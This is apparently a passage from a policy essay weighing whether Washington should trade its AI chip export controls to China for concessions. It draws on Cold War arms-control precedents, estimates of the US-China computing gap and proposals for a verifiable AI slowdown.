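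China won't make concessions for something it can already get, so Washington has to close the routes around the controls before it can trade the controls for much. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy American technology. These threats may work, but they target friendly governments. In the 1980s, by contrast, the NATO governments had themselves asked for the missiles, at least in part.

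Allies also have to live with Washington's changes of mind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including users in allied countries, who had no warning. A government that had restricted its own companies' sales to China at Washington's request would have a similar complaint if Washington then traded the restrictions away.

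### China's counter-chip

The biggest difference from the Cold War cases is that the United States needs Chinese minerals, whereas it needed very little from the Soviet economy. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology behind AI layer by layer and finds that China dominates critical raw materials while the United States and its allies dominate semiconductors.

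Each country can therefore withhold something the other needs, and China's ability to retaliate reduces what it must offer to get the American controls lifted. Suppose the controls are worth 40 to Washington, but China's mineral restrictions do 30 worth of harm to the United States for as long as the controls last. Keeping the controls is then worth only 10. Washington may give up a control just to get the minerals back, which leaves it no better off than before the dispute. According to GZERO Media, this is roughly what happened in 2025, when Trump backed down after China's retaliation proved effective.

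Moscow never had a weapon quite like this. It could build more missiles, but that took years and did no immediate damage to American factories.

### What the computing gap implies for the price

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how the American lead in computing power would change under two policies. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, so a gap of 5x means the American total is five times the Chinese total.

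Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. The gap would peak at 7x in 2027 and then shrink. Under strict enforcement, the United States would cancel the H200 licences and crack down on smuggling and remote access, which would raise the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x. The 2030 gap would depend heavily on how many chips China could make. The table's last column divides Rhodium's gaps, assuming the American total is the same under both policies.

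| Year and Chinese chip production | Gap, transactional policy | Gap, strict enforcement | China's computing power under the transactional policy, as a multiple of its total under strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7x | 12x | 1.7 |
| 2030, weak production | 5x | 17x | 3.4 |
| 2030, strong production | 3x | 5x | 1.7 |

The last column roughly shows what Beijing could gain from a deal. If China's chip industry disappoints, relaxing the controls would more than triple its computing power in 2030. If the industry does well, the multiple would be half as large, about the same as in 2027. On these figures, the controls would not lose their value by 2030, as long as the United States enforced them strictly until then. People who want Washington to trade them soon, before China catches up, may be exaggerating how quickly they will lose value.

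The two governments might also fail to agree on terms because they expect different things from Chinese chip production. Each step up in AI ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so it makes sense to count in doublings. Relaxing the controls is worth about 1.8 doublings in 2030 if Chinese production is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Suppose Washington thinks weak production is 80% likely and Beijing thinks it is only 20% likely. Washington then expects to give up about 1.6 doublings, and Beijing expects to receive 0.9. If both value a doubling equally, Washington will ask for more than Beijing will offer. Chinese officials have good reason to sound confident about their chips, so Washington can't easily tell whether their low offer is sincere.

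The benefit of strict controls depends heavily on whether they cause China to build more chips. The table compares the policies at the same level of Chinese production. But if strict enforcement led to strong production and a relaxed policy led to weak production, both would end in a gap of 5x. Strict controls would then have given the United States a larger advantage for some years, but no extra advantage by 2030.

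Rhodium thinks Washington is more likely to do something in between, because rival advisers and fear of retaliation will stop Trump from committing to either policy. Beijing would then offer even less in a deal. It would make large concessions to avoid a 17x gap only if it believed strict enforcement was coming, and that is hard to believe when Washington keeps changing course.

Estimates of the gap differ by nearly as much as the policies are expected to change it. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress thought H200 exports would cut the American lead in 2026 from about 10x to at most 5x, according to *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's computing power and countries other than the United States and China 10%, which leaves the United States with about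 five times China's share. It projects that this gap will last through 2027. These estimates may count different chips and owners, so they aren't strictly comparable.

A lead in computing power also doesn't translate directly into better AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published the day after Rhodium's estimates, puts Chinese models only six or seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies save computing power by copying methods that American companies have already shown to work and by training their models on the output of American models. Without that help, the newsletter estimates, Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind. The chip controls are therefore only one of the things keeping China behind, and relaxing them might help China less than the ratios suggest.

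### Should Washington trade them?

McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, he recommended that the United States hold narrow talks with China about AI safety while greatly tightening its chip controls and refusing to negotiate over them. He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and that closing the loopholes in the controls could increase the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then see limits on AI as a way to restrain the United States and would have a reason to negotiate seriously. He distrusts broader talks because China sent diplomats, not technical experts, to the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

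The Cold War gives this strategy only mixed support. Moscow made better offers after NATO deployed its missiles, but it refused a freeze in 1967 and a MIRV ban in 1970 because it was behind and expected to catch up. McGuire's strategy depends on China losing hope of catching up, which is more plausible at 17x than at 5x. He is less convincing about verification. He thinks an agreement now would be impossible to verify, but that China would comply with a later one for fear that better American AI would detect cheating, and he does not explain how that AI would find a hidden model.

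**Keeping the controls could help the United States slow down.** Amodei wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The controls provide some of the lead that would make a slowdown safe. If Washington gave them up in exchange for a Chinese promise to slow down and China broke that promise, the United States would have lost the means to slow down alone.

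On this view the controls are too valuable to trade away, which is awkward for people who want an AI agreement. Those who most want China to slow down are least willing to offer it chips in return. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies, so the policy would help its business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. China's government was hostile, and Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that its commerce ministry criticised the first essay.

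ChinaTalk's article suggests that the United States may need an agreement less than Amodei's critics assume. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose six months of models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might barely change. But *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, LessWrong, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work. ChinaTalk's argument also relies partly on China being short of chips, so it supports keeping the controls even if it weakens the case for a treaty.

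*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Companies can smuggle them, better methods reduce the need for them, and countries also gain an advantage by putting AI to use quickly, which doesn't always require the largest models. The paper recommends seeking leverage through several layers of control shared with allies, including limits on computing power for training, checks on who uses models through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users can ask the models to do.

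This is good advice about control, but the article doesn't propose a better bargaining chip. Access to American models is one candidate. Its owner can withdraw it, which is an advantage over chips, but it would also give Chinese companies more output to train on. Layers that several governments had built together would also be harder for Washington to trade, because all those governments would have to agree.

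Nvidia and Huang argue for easing the controls because they push China to build its own chips, while selling American ones would make China depend on them. In the 2025 debate over the H20, a chip below Nvidia's best, Republican Senator Todd Young also worried that blocking it could give ground to Chinese companies. The argument is strongest if controls cause strong Chinese production and sales prevent it. In that case the gap is 5x in 2030 with either policy, but selling also gives the United States revenue and a customer it could threaten to cut off.

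China's behaviour since 2025 is the main evidence against this. GZERO Media points out that China already depends on American chips enough to smuggle them, yet is still investing heavily in its own. *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), by the commentator Jordamøn, reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block H200 imports in January 2026, the month Washington cleared them for sale, and that Nvidia had earned nothing from them in China by April. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the Commerce Department took no action on the applications. Beijing seems to accept American chips abroad while protecting its own manufacturers at home.

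Dependence is also hard to use as leverage without destroying it. When Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, it showed Beijing the risk of depending on Nvidia.

Some supporters of the controls would relax them only in a signed agreement that both sides can check. They argue that relaxing them earlier would remove Beijing's best reason to agree to slow down. This is close to Cooper's advice that restraint on weapons should come at the end of a negotiation, and the INF Treaty is the best precedent for it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) adds that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one.

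Opponents reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage, and that a deal is more likely to fail for lack of trust. Easing some controls early might build that trust. But Washington eased the H200 rules early, and China responded by blocking the chips, which suggests little goodwill.

Even under a signed agreement, chips would make promises easier to break. A more cautious version might offer China computing power on yearly renewable rentals, instead of chips, in return for allowing evaluators into the largest Chinese AI companies. The United States could end the rentals if China barred the evaluators. This would resemble the dual-track approach, with strict enforcement as the default if China refused the offer. It would need a president willing to enforce the rules for years and then stop, and a Congress that had left the president the power to stop.

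Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept such an exchange. In September 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the American side had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks.
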